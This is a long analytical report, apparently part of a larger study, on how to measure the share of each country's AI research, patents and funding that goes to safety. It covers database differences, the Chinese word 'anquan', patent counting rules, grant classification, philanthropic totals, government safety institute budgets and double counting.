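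Other databases give such different totals for China that the choice of source can matter more than the language gap. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), a news report on a Chinese white paper, gives 273,900 Chinese AI publications for 2024 alone, while ETO has 459,932 for six years. The white paper puts China at 29% of the world total, which implies about 940,000 AI publications worldwide in one year, three times ETO's annual average. Chinese-language work missing from ETO therefore can't explain most of the difference in China's totals, and the white paper must use a much wider definition of AI research or a much larger database.

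Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* even reverses the order of the two countries. It uses the Dimensions database and finds that American institutions produced over 772,000 AI papers in about a decade, or 30% of the world's, while China produced about 465,000, or 18%. The safety papers and the AI papers therefore have to come from the same database. If an analyst took the two countries' shares of safety research from ETO and their shares of AI research from Dimensions, the specialisation index would be 21 ÷ 30 for the United States and 12 ÷ 18 for China, or about 0.7 for both, and the difference between them would disappear.

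### One word for safety and security

A search in Chinese raises another problem, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses *safety* to mean protecting people from harm that AI systems could cause, through accidents or misuse, and *security* to mean protecting the AI systems themselves from attack. Where a Chinese text could mean either, it uses "AI safety/security". The newsletter ChinAI does the same when it translates the title of a 2025 Chinese report as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

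The ambiguity could distort a count in either direction. A search for the Chinese phrase "AI *anquan*" would find papers on protecting training data from theft, which ETO's broad definition doesn't normally cover. Concordia found that Chinese industry associations with *anquan* projects focused mainly on data security and on controlling the content models produce, and much less on frontier safety. Counting all work labeled *anquan* would therefore make China look more focused on frontier risks than it is.

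The opposite mistake can happen when a Chinese author writes an English abstract. The author might describe work on defending a model against manipulated inputs as "AI security", and a search for "AI safety" would miss the paper even though it meets ETO's definition. Concordia includes some subjects that overlap safety and security, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks and the ability of models to withstand adversarial attacks, but excludes the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

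### Concordia's count of frontier safety papers

Concordia built its own list of Chinese papers instead of relying on a database classifier. It collected preprints and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It included only papers on frontier models, here mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Concordia acknowledges that this restriction excludes many safety papers on smaller models, and says this is one reason it found little interpretability research.

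It found an average of six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. The later rate is nearly 180 a year, about a twelfth of the roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles that ETO's figures imply for 2024. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research would therefore fall outside a definition limited to frontier models.

Wagner and Lindblad (2026) announced a new edition of the report and an interactive companion website in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on July 14, 2026. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia's database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. The podcast describes this as a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. But Concordia's earlier report showed six a month for most of 2023, so the increase since then is closer to eight- to tenfold.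 The increase since early 2024 is three- to fourfold.

That is still fast growth in the number of papers. But Concordia doesn't count all Chinese papers on large models, so its list can't show whether safety makes up a larger share of them than before. Research on these models has expanded enormously since 2023, and some of the new papers exist because AI tools have made papers easier to write.

The podcast's host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. If the number is near 50, China has already caught up, but if it is a few hundred, those countries produce several times as many as China. Listing US papers by hand under Concordia's rules would settle how the two countries compare, and it would not be an enormous job even at a few hundred papers a month.

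Concordia's list also shows that it can be hard to assign a paper to a country. Concordia counts a ByteDance research group as Chinese, although the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. It also counts a group at Microsoft Research Asia as Chinese. Counting by company headquarters would make ByteDance's papers Chinese and Microsoft's American, while counting by where the researchers work might do the reverse.

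### Countries that collaborate a lot

ETO's whole counting gives countries that collaborate often higher totals than fractional counting would, and the effect is proportionally larger for the partner with fewer papers. If the United States and China wrote 1,000 of their safety articles together, with equal numbers of authors from each country, fractional counting would lower each country's total by 500 articles, or 4% for the United States and 7% for China.

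Some rankings by safety share are quite sensitive to how international a country's safety papers are compared with its other AI papers. Suppose half of all British and Canadian AI articles have foreign co-authors, who make up half the authors on each, and British safety articles follow the same pattern. Canada's lead over the United Kingdom, 3.4% to 3.2%, would disappear if 57% of Canadian safety articles were international instead of 50%, and a difference that small could easily exist.

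Germany's lead over the United Kingdom is more robust. On the same assumptions, it would disappear only if at least 76% of German safety articles had foreign co-authors. Fractional counting could not eliminate America's lead over China. Even if every American safety paper had foreign co-authors and only half of other American AI papers did, America's share would fall from 4.5% to about 3%, still twice China's.

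Actual collaboration rates would be better than assumed ones, and ETO has some of the necessary data. Its cross-border dataset gives the number of joint safety articles for each pair of countries in each year. A paper with authors in New York, Oxford and Beijing counts once for each of the three pairs, so adding up all of Britain's pairs would count that paper twice. ETO also omits any year in which a pair produced fewer than 25 joint articles, because it considers such small numbers unreliable. Safety is a small field, so this removes many pairs entirely and affects smaller countries most. Converting the national figures to fractional counts would require a country for every author of each article, and some affiliations are missing.

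## Patents

Counts of papers miss many of the inventions that companies develop for sale, but patent counts could capture some of them. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a public description of how it works. There seems to be no published figure for safety's share of each country's AI patents. The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses safety patents in its country scores, but those scores don't measure this share, and the closest other counts are too small or too vague to calculate it from.

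### Finding the AI patents

Calculating the share of a country's AI patents that address safety and alignment first requires a count of its AI patents. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) searched patent titles and abstracts for 21 AI techniques and their synonyms. In *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), Fang, Gu and colleagues instead trained a language model on hand-labelled American patents. The model found 91.3% of the AI patents, and 97.0% of the patents it picked were about AI.

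Totals for AI patents vary widely. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the UN agency for intellectual property, gives more than 435,000 AI inventions in patent documents published in 2025. The data company IFI Claims counted 209,518 AI patent applications for that year, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026). One invention often leads to several applications, so IFI's number would be larger than WIPO's if both counts covered the same patents and defined AI the same way. The same number of safety patents would be about twice as large a share of IFI's total as of WIPO's.

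### Picking out safety

Patent offices label each application with codes from the International Patent Classification. Searching by code would be the easiest way to find safety patents, but there seems to be no code for AI safety as a whole. The nearest is G06N 5/045, for explainable and interpretable AI, which dates from January 2023 according to Patent Classification Explorer's *G06N 5/045*. TREA's *Explanation of inference steps* lists, under the matching American and European code, a patent granted to the company UMNAI in July 2025 with behavioural prediction, boundary settings and safety in its title. But G06N 5/045 doesn't cover robustness, bias or content filtering. Unless patent offices have relabelled older patents, a count based on it would also show a jump in 2023 caused by the new code rather than by a change in research.

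The broader patent surveys don't have a safety category either. ETO's Map of Patents takes its AI subfields from a standard classification of computing topics. The Japan Patent Office's *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025), a worldwide survey of AI filings, covers eight fields, including image processing and deep reinforcement learning but not safety.

A search for safety patents therefore has to use keywords or a trained classifier. ETO already adds keywords to its codes for technologies too new to have enough codes of their own. "Safety" would be a poor keyword because many patents use AI to make something else safe. CSET groups related patents into clusters, including one of 3,424 patents on detecting falls and preventing injuries and another on warning of leaks in oil and gas wells. Both contain AI patents. A search for "AI" and "safety" could return many of these, but the broad safety definition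 would exclude nearly all of them.

Applicants also change their vocabulary. WIPO found 126 inventions described as autoregressive models in 2023 and 557 in 2025, while those described as large language models rose from 881 to over 14,100. Large language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one piece at a time, so the difference probably reflects a change in wording. A safety search could miss inventions in the same way if applicants switched from "content moderation" to "guardrail".

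### One invention, several countries

Companies often apply for a patent on the same invention in several countries. To avoid counting it more than once, analysts group the applications into a *patent family*, whose members share one or more original filings. WIPO explains that definitions differ in how many of these filings the members must share. Suppose a company files two applications on a chatbot filter, then a third that builds on both. Under a strict definition, the third starts a new family because its original filings don't exactly match those of either earlier application. Under a loose definition, all three belong to one family.

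Each family then needs a country. Suppose an engineer who lives in India invents the filter, her employer is a German company, and the company files first in the United States and later in China. There are three ways to assign the family:

- By inventor, it belongs to India. NCSES's *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances* follows this rule.
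- By applicant, it belongs to Germany. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* mentions this option but uses the inventor's location instead.
- By office of first filing, it belongs to the United States. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) follows this rule.

If the German company belonged to a Japanese group, a ranking by ultimate owner, which WIPO has used for companies, would give a fourth answer, Japan.

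The filing-office rule is a particular problem in Europe. If the company had filed first at the European Patent Office, Our World in Data would have credited the patent family to that office and not to any country. The rule also favours the United States over China. According to CSET, 90% of applications at China's patent office from 2009 to 2019 were domestic, compared with 48% at the American office. A ministry that wants to compare patents with papers should assign patents by inventor, since this best reflects where the work was done.

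### The published counts

The best documented count is a small part of *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023). The review searched the US patent office's database for "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI", and for the same phrases with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. The search returned 67 patents. One author read them and removed 30 as unrelated, some of which had matched only because they contained wording such as "responsible for AI". Two authors then read the titles and abstracts of the other 37 and removed nine more, leaving 28.

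That left 28 patents. Explainability was a theme in 13 of them, fairness in 11, governance in six and security in two, with some patents counted under more than one theme. The review doesn't break them down by country.

Only 42% of the search results proved relevant when read, so the raw number of hits would have been badly wrong. The search phrases probably also missed far more relevant patents than they found. For example, an engineer who patents a defence against manipulated images has no reason to call it "responsible AI" in the application. The Japan Patent Office counts about 52,500 American AI patent families, and 28 is roughly 0.05% of that, a percentage that mostly reflects the choice of search terms.

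A second set of figures is much larger but harder to interpret. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) cites a Chinese research academy for the claim that, as of April 2022, privacy protection accounted for 63% of the world's AI patents, interpretability for 10% and fairness for 6%. These are probably shares of patents on *trustworthy* AI, because they can't be right for all AI patents, which cover everything from medical scans to crop genetics. If so, most of that category is privacy work, which ETO's definition of safety largely leaves out, so a country could lead in trustworthy AI patents without doing much safety research.

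Automated labelling has also gone badly so far. The Tyche Institute's *Patent Topology* describes an attempt to map patents on what it calls the AI trust stack. The project started with 647,410 records, more than three quarters of which were duplicates. A check of the subject labels assigned by its software found only 17% correct by a strict standard and 32% by a lenient one, so the project rejected them and now requires people to review the groups of patents. Fang and colleagues' 97% shows that software can recognise AI patents very well, but they had a large set of hand-labelled examples to train on, and recognising safety patents would need a separate set.

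### Patents that cite safety papers

ETO offers an indirect measure by counting how many patents cite each research article in its database. It gets the citations from The Lens, one of the sources for its Merged Academic Corpus, and matches them to its articles. ETO has already labelled the articles as safety research or not, so it doesn't need to search for safety patents or classify them. ETO says its Research Almanac is meant partly to show how many articles in a field are eventually cited by patents.

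The fraction of safety articles cited in patents is useful when compared with the fraction for all AI articles from the same years. A lower fraction for safety may mean that companies use safety research less, or that they use it in ways they don't patent.

Counting patent citations to safety papers measures how much safety research influences inventors, not how many safety inventions there are. A patent on speech recognition might cite a paper on adversarial attacks only to explain how the invention differs from earlier work. Each citation is also credited to the country of the cited paper. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors rely heavily on American technology, while much less knowledge flows the other way. A high count for American safety papers could therefore partly reflect what Chinese companies are building.

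Patent citations also take years to appear, because someone has to read the paper, invent something and apply for a patent, and then the patent office has to publish the application. Very few patents could yet have cited a safety paper from 2025, however useful companies find it.

### Delay

Patent offices typically publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, so as of December 2026, most applications filed since mid-2025 are still unpublished. The steep rise in safety papers at the leading AI conferences began in 2024, so any matching rise in patents would have started to show only recently. Patent offices take even longer to decide whether to grant a patent, and ETO leaves out the latest three years when it calculates how often patents in a cluster are granted.

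The delay also means the same invention can appear in different years in different datasets. WIPO counts generative AI inventions by publication date, NCSES counts patent families by the date of their first grant, and ETO uses the first filing date to measure the size of its clusters. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank has 2,985 generative AI families, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. They would produce a spike in 2023 in a series based on filing dates and in 2025 in one based on publication dates.

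### Different reasons to patent

A single company can greatly change a national total, as SoftBank did in Japan. Japan's generative AI inventions rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, moving Japan past South Korea into third place. Without SoftBank, the 2025 figure would have been under 900. Safety patents are much rarer than generative AI patents, so a far smaller burst of filings could make a country look like a world leader in safety.

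China has by far the most AI patents. The Japan Patent Office counts about 441,000 Chinese patent families, more than eight times the American number. More than half of the Chinese families are still pending, but among families with patents in force, the ratio is still a little under seven to one. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) also finds that China has the most AI patents, but that American patents have the most impact as measured by citations. Fang and colleagues found that stock markets value AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, including those held by Chinese universities and state-owned companies.

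Patent counts distort the safety share when countries differ in how readily they patent safety research compared with other AI research. If a country is simply more likely to patent all its AI research, its safety patents and total AI patents rise in proportion, so the share stays the same. Suppose countries E and F each produce 10,000 AI inventions, of which 300 (3%) are about safety, and each patents 40% of the others. If E patents 10% of its safety inventions, it has 30 safety patents among 3,910, or 0.8%. If F patents 30% of its safety inventions, it has 90 among 3,970, or 2.3%. F looks almost three times as focused on safety as E, though safety makes up the same share of both countries' inventions.

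SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that a few large companies dominate AI patenting in the United States, whereas universities and state-owned companies play a large part in China. Universities publish much of the world's safety research. Chinese universities could well patent more of theirs than American universities do, in which case a patent count would make China look more focused on safety than its papers suggest.

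One possible remedy is to count only inventions with patents or applications in at least two jurisdictions, since companies rarely pay for this unless they expect an invention to be valuable. Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 would qualify. This rule would remove most of the mass filing, but it would also undercount Chinese inventions, because Chinese applicants file mainly at home, and leave out recent inventions whose owners haven't yet applied abroad.

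### Secrecy and free release

Some companies with large safety teams hardly patent at all. OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, while Alphabet had 1,083 families in generative AI alone. OpenAI's filings cover product features such as code generation and text editing, and WIPO infers from this that the company relies mostly on trade secrets and speed. Secrecy makes particular sense for methods of training a model to behave well. To patent such a method, the owner must publish it, and would then have trouble proving that a competitor had used it, because the training happens on the competitor's own computers.

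Other researchers give their methods away. Someone who develops a test for deceptive models usually wants every company to run it, and a licence fee would discourage companies from using it. In a keynote talk, Choi (2025) listed the results of South Korea's state programme on explainable AI for 2017 to 2021 as 87 papers at top conferences, 45 in leading journals, 44 open-source projects and 37 patents, only two of which had been registered. A count of granted patents would have included only those two results from four and a half years of work.

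A country with few safety patents might therefore be keeping its safety research secret, sharing it freely, or not doing any. These cases look the same in a patent count, although only sharing the research helps others make their systems safer.

### Which parts of safety patents can capture

Patents work best for safety features that customers will pay for or regulators will require. Vehicle safety is the clearest case, because carmakers can sell safety systems and can sometimes detect copying by examining a rival's car. PatSnap, a patent analysis company, found over 60 filings on checking whether the AI in highway-driving systems perceives its surroundings reliably. They came from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Europe and the United States, and at least five belonged to the driving-software company StradVision.

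Content filters and watermarking are also reasonable candidates for patents, because they are parts of products and involve a definite technical procedure that an applicant can describe. Watermarking hides a signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can later identify them. A country with many companies that sell these tools would probably have a good number of patents on them.

Most frontier safety research gives companies much less to patent. Interpretability, the largest topic in the conference counts, often produces findings about how a model works instead of something to sell. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are most useful when many developers share them, and a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason can't normally be patented. A patent count would therefore give some information about research that fits the broad definition of safety, mainly in industries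 such as cars, but very little about whether a country is working on the problem of losing control of highly capable systems.

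## Grants, philanthropy and company spending

The main philanthropic funders gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Among governments, the United Kingdom publishes enough for a rough estimate of safety's share of AI funding. About 12% of the money for its national AI plan goes to its AI Security Institute. Companies may well spend more on safety than philanthropists or governments do, but they disclose very little.

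Funding figures are more current than papers or patents, because funders commit money before the research is done. They are also easier to misread, since the same money can pass through several organisations and some announced funding is never spent.

### Public research grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and China's National Natural Science Foundation (NSFC) publish information on the projects they fund, as does the European Union in its CORDIS database. A typical entry lists a project's title, recipient and amount, often with a summary. An analyst can label these summaries much as ETO labels papers, then divide the money for safety grants by the money for all AI grants.

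A single labelling decision matters far more when safety research is measured by money instead of by number of projects. Suppose a country awards $200 million in AI grants. Six small safety projects receive $3 million of this, and a new research centre receives $20 million to pursue five aims, one of which is safety. If the classifier labels the centre as safety research, the safety share is 11.5%. If it doesn't, the share is 1.5%. Crediting a fifth of the centre's money to safety gives 3.5%, which is probably closest to the truth, but a yes-or-no classifier can't divide a grant this way.

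Grant summaries also describe what applicants plan to do, in words meant to persuade a panel. When several American universities win a joint NSF project, each often gets a separate award with the same abstract, which inflates a count of projects but not the total funding.

A quicker method is to add up the funding for programmes dedicated to safety. The NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth about $20 million, in 2023 with Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) as a partner. The NSF also runs a newer programme, AI Forge, with the defence research agency DARPA. It funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness through one-year awards of about $1.5 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from an online grant platform. This method misses safety projects funded by general AI programmes.

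Classifying grants by programme description can overcount safety research. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), in an English translation, describes a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. Explainability is on ETO's list of safety topics, so the whole programme could be counted as safety research. But the 2026 topics listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry, a data governance platform run by AI agents, and generative models for scientific computing. Most of these would not obviously meet even the broad safety definition. NYU Shanghai also translates the programme's name as "interpretable" where the other translation has "explainable", so an English keyword search could give different results for the same Chinese text.

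Other Chinese programmes are less transparent. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) announces a large national AI programme, but the research topics are in the full guide, which applicants must log in or contact the university to get. Safety may get more public money in the next few years, because China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 is the first to include AI safety. Such plans influence budgets, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but a mention in the plan doesn't show how much will be spent.

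### Government safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to study and test advanced AI systems. Their budgets are easier to find than spending on safety grants because nobody has to classify individual projects. The table gives figures for the two best documented, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Institute | Budget for 2026 | What comes next |
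|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m (about $80m), April 2026 to March 2027 | £60m a year until March 2030, plus £120m announced in October 2026 |
| US CAISI | $11m, October 2025 to September 2026 | $28m requested for the following year |

The regular British figures come from the research plans of the UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025). The institute had £66 million in 2025/26. Its planned budget falls by 9% to £60 million a year and then stays flat, while the department's overall research budget grows faster than inflation. The £120 million equals two years of the institute's planned budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported it as an additional investment. If the government spread it evenly over the four years of the plan, the institute would have £90 million a year.

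The American figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The current budget isn't entirely clear. The presentation gives $11.0 million, while the text accompanying the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI.

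At current budgets, the British institute has about seven times as much money as CAISI, its American counterpart, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller. The requested increase, to $28 million, would reduce that to about three times. It would also raise CAISI's share of NIST's budget from 0.6% to 3.3%, but about two thirds of that rise would come from cuts elsewhere, because the same request shrinks NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. If NIST's budget stayed the same, CAISI's share would rise to only 1.5%. A larger share is therefore weak evidence that a government is giving safety more priority when the total budget is being cut.

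Comparing institutes' budgets can also make a country appear to spend nothing on safety. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and doesn't appear set up to test models itself. Several of its members do test models, presumably out of their own budgets. Canada, France and India also built their institutes around existing organisations, so a low institute budget there wouldn't necessarily mean that little public money goes to safety.

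Only part of an institute's budget pays for research. DSIT lists all of the British institute's money under research and development, but the institute also tests companies' models before release, so less than the full £60 million goes toward finding new safety methods.

### Philanthropy

Private donors give far more to AI safety than either institute receives. Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. The totals in the table are sums of the bulletin's figures, many of which are estimates.

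| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
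| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Its share falls because other funders are increasing their giving even faster, but it would still give four times as much as the next largest funder. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so the field depends on one couple somewhat more than the table shows.

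Both totals cover more than technical safety research. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which isn't limited to AI. The $1 billion for 2026 is also for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient has reported a narrower figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" in 2025. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people, so that figure also includes courses, events and office space.

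The narrower figure exceeds the total listed for 2025 in the public database of Coefficient's AI fund, so the database is incomplete. Coefficient also appears to revise the dates or categories of some grants, which would explain why the 2025 total for the catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026. An analyst comparing downloads from different dates could mistake such revisions for a decline in 2025 funding.

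Acknowledgements in papers also indicate who pays for safety research. The dataset of papers at three leading conferences, described earlier, includes a search of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appears as a funder in 120 of them. The next most frequent funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people working on AI risk, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with eight.

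The same philanthropist dominates the dollar figures, but 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with available text did. So most safety papers at these conferences now come from researchers with no visible connection to the specialist funders. Many of these researchers presumably rely on university salaries, company budgets and ordinary science grants.

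The count of 120 is probably too low, because the search covered only the beginning of each paper and the first part of the acknowledgements, and an organisation that gets a general grant from Coefficient may not mention it in every paper its staff write. The true number would have to be several times higher for philanthropy to account for most of the papers. The search also counts a paper once whether the funder paid for a student's travel or the entire project.

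A national comparison also has to assign philanthropic money to countries, and the funder's location is a poor guide to where the funded work takes place. The Astralis Foundation, for example, is based in the UK and has a sister foundation in Sweden, but it funds work in Asia, including China, as well as in Europe. Assigning money to the country where the recipient works would match how ETO assigns papers, but Manifund's summary doesn't break the totals down by recipient country.

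### What companies disclose

AI companies employ some of the largest safety teams, but their accounts generally don't separate safety from other research and development. ByteDance, for example, has a new safety department, according to Wagner and Lindblad, but that doesn't show how much the department spends. The safety funding that companies do announce is mostly for people outside the company.

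| Company or group | Announced support | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $250m over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents | Computing power |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200m for a UK biosecurity initiative | Credits for using their models |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | At least $10m since 2023 for safety research | Grants |
| OpenAI | $7.5m for the UK's Alignment Project | Contribution to a shared fund |
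| Mercor, which sells AI training data | $5m for safety research | Grants and services |

The two largest items are computing power or model credits rather than cash. A company can value these at the price it charges customers, though providing them may cost it much less. The £200 million in credits, reported by Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), is also for biosecurity, so much of it may go toward using AI against disease rather than making AI safer. NVIDIA's pledge works out to $50 million a year, more than half the British institute's planned budget, but it can't be spent on salaries.

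OpenAI made the best-known pledge about a company's own research. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never received close to 20%.

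Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, safety's share of its computing power would have fallen over time. The 20% applied to what the company had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have bought a great deal more since. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. A pledge meant to hold safety's share steady has to apply to each year's computing power, and outsiders have to be able to check it.

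Deciding which computing power to count as safety research would also be difficult. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product. If a company counted all such training as safety research, its reported share could be very high without any change in what it does. An outside auditor would need the company's definition of safety research along with the percentage.

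### A ratio for the United Kingdom

The UK publishes figures for safety and for AI as a whole under the same plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government set aside £2 billion to carry out its AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240 million, or 12%, is for the AI Security Institute. That amount matches the £60 million a year over four years in DSIT's research plans.

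The 12% ratio is nearly four times the 3.2% of British AI papers that are about safety, but it isn't the share of the UK's public AI research money that goes to safety. The £2 billion includes a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. Excluding the unit would raise the ratio. The £2 billion also probably leaves out most of the ordinary grants that UKRI makes to university AI researchers, and including them would lower the ratio.

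UKRI expects to spend £38.6 billion over the four years. If 3% of that went to AI projects outside the plan, it would add about £1.16 billion to the denominator. If 3.2% of that added amount went to safety, matching the safety share of British papers, it would add £37 million to the numerator. Both percentages are assumptions, used only to show how much the ratio depends on the missing grants.

| What the ratio covers | Safety money | AI money | Ratio |
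|---|---|---|---|
| The action plan as published | £240m | £2bn | 12% |
| The plan without the Sovereign AI Unit | £240m | £1.5bn | 16% |
| The plan plus assumed UKRI grants | £277m | £3.16bn | 9% |
| The plan plus assumed company research | £240m | £6bn | 4% |

The last row adds company spending to the denominator. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money leads to about £2 of private research investment in the long run. At that rate, the £2 billion would lead to another £4 billion, which reduces the ratio to 4%. DSIT's estimate is an average for research of all kinds, and it covers only private investment that public money helps bring about. The UK is home to Google DeepMind, so actual company spending on AI research could be much higher and the ratio even lower.

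Companies also do safety research, and leaving it out of the numerator while counting their other research in the denominator makes the ratio too low. If 2% of the companies' £4 billion went to safety, total safety spending would be £320 million and the ratio 5.3%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual percentage, so a ministry should publish the public ratio separately and not combine it with a guess about the private sector.

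Adding the institute's extra £120 million from the October 2026 package to both figures would give 17%, provided the government spends it within the same four years. The rest of the package is harder to classify. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to spread AI's benefits, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. Reuters put the security funding at about £600 million, with biosecurity getting the largest part. The biosecurity funding includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. These projects mostly use AI to protect people from disease, and ETO's definition doesn't count using AI to make something else safer. Counting the whole £600 million as AI safety research would more than triple the £240 million.

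### Why data centres are not research spending

The denominator for a company depends heavily on how its data centres are counted. Most of a large data centre's capacity may go to answering customers' questions, which is production rather than research. Only the part that researchers use for experiments and training new models belongs in a research budget. A data centre also lasts for years, so its full price shouldn't be compared with a single year of safety spending.

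Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research this year, including $100 million on safety, and another $20 billion on building data centres. Safety's share of research spending is 5%, but it falls to less than 0.5% if the entire construction cost is included. If researchers use a fifth of the new capacity and the equipment lasts five years, only $800 million of the construction cost belongs to this year's research, and the share is 3.6%. The share would be higher if the safety team used some of that capacity, because part of the $800 million would then count as safety spending.

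Press comparisons between safety budgets and the cost of the AI building boom therefore make safety's share of AI research look smaller than it is. They do show how small safety spending is relative to the industry's total investment, but that ratio depends mostly on how many data centres companies are building to serve customers.

### Counting the same money twice

Grants often pass through several organisations, and each may report the full amount. For example, the AI Security Institute runs the UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, but the money comes from governments, companies and foundations, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The total is £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*.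 Anyone who counts the £27 million as British public funding and also counts OpenAI's contribution as company funding counts that contribution twice, and the same applies to every other backer's contribution.

The project's first 60 grants went to work in eight countries, so the country that funds research can differ from the country where it is done. Work by a Canadian or Australian team would count toward the UK in a tally by funder, but toward the team's own country in a tally by recipient.

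Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals also causes double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the safety research nonprofit secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among its main supporters. Their own totals should already include these contributions, so adding the $30 million would count much of it twice.

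The table can count the same money twice, in different years. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 small grants worth $9.15 million in total, almost all of them in 2026. Some of that money probably came from Coefficient, in which case the table counts it in both years. Manifund says that such repeats shouldn't change the overall picture much. This seems right for its own list, since BlueDot's grants are less than 1% of the 2026 total. Double counting is a bigger problem when adding up philanthropy, public grants and the income of research organisations.

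Analysts can avoid double counting by recording money only at its original source, which shows who pays for safety research, or only at its final recipient, which shows where the research happens. Recording it at the final recipient is better for comparing countries, but this requires tracing grants through the organisations in between, which don't always publish what they pass on.

### Announced and spent

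Many of the figures above are for money promised rather than paid. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had paid out just under $200 million, about a quarter. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of models. By November 1 it had not published a list of those grants.

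Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is also a plan. By mid-October, its public database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds. Manifund names three more grants missing from the database, worth about $240 million together, though one is spread over two years. The total is about $527 million, roughly half of the plan. The rest may be grants that Coefficient hasn't published or money it hasn't committed yet.

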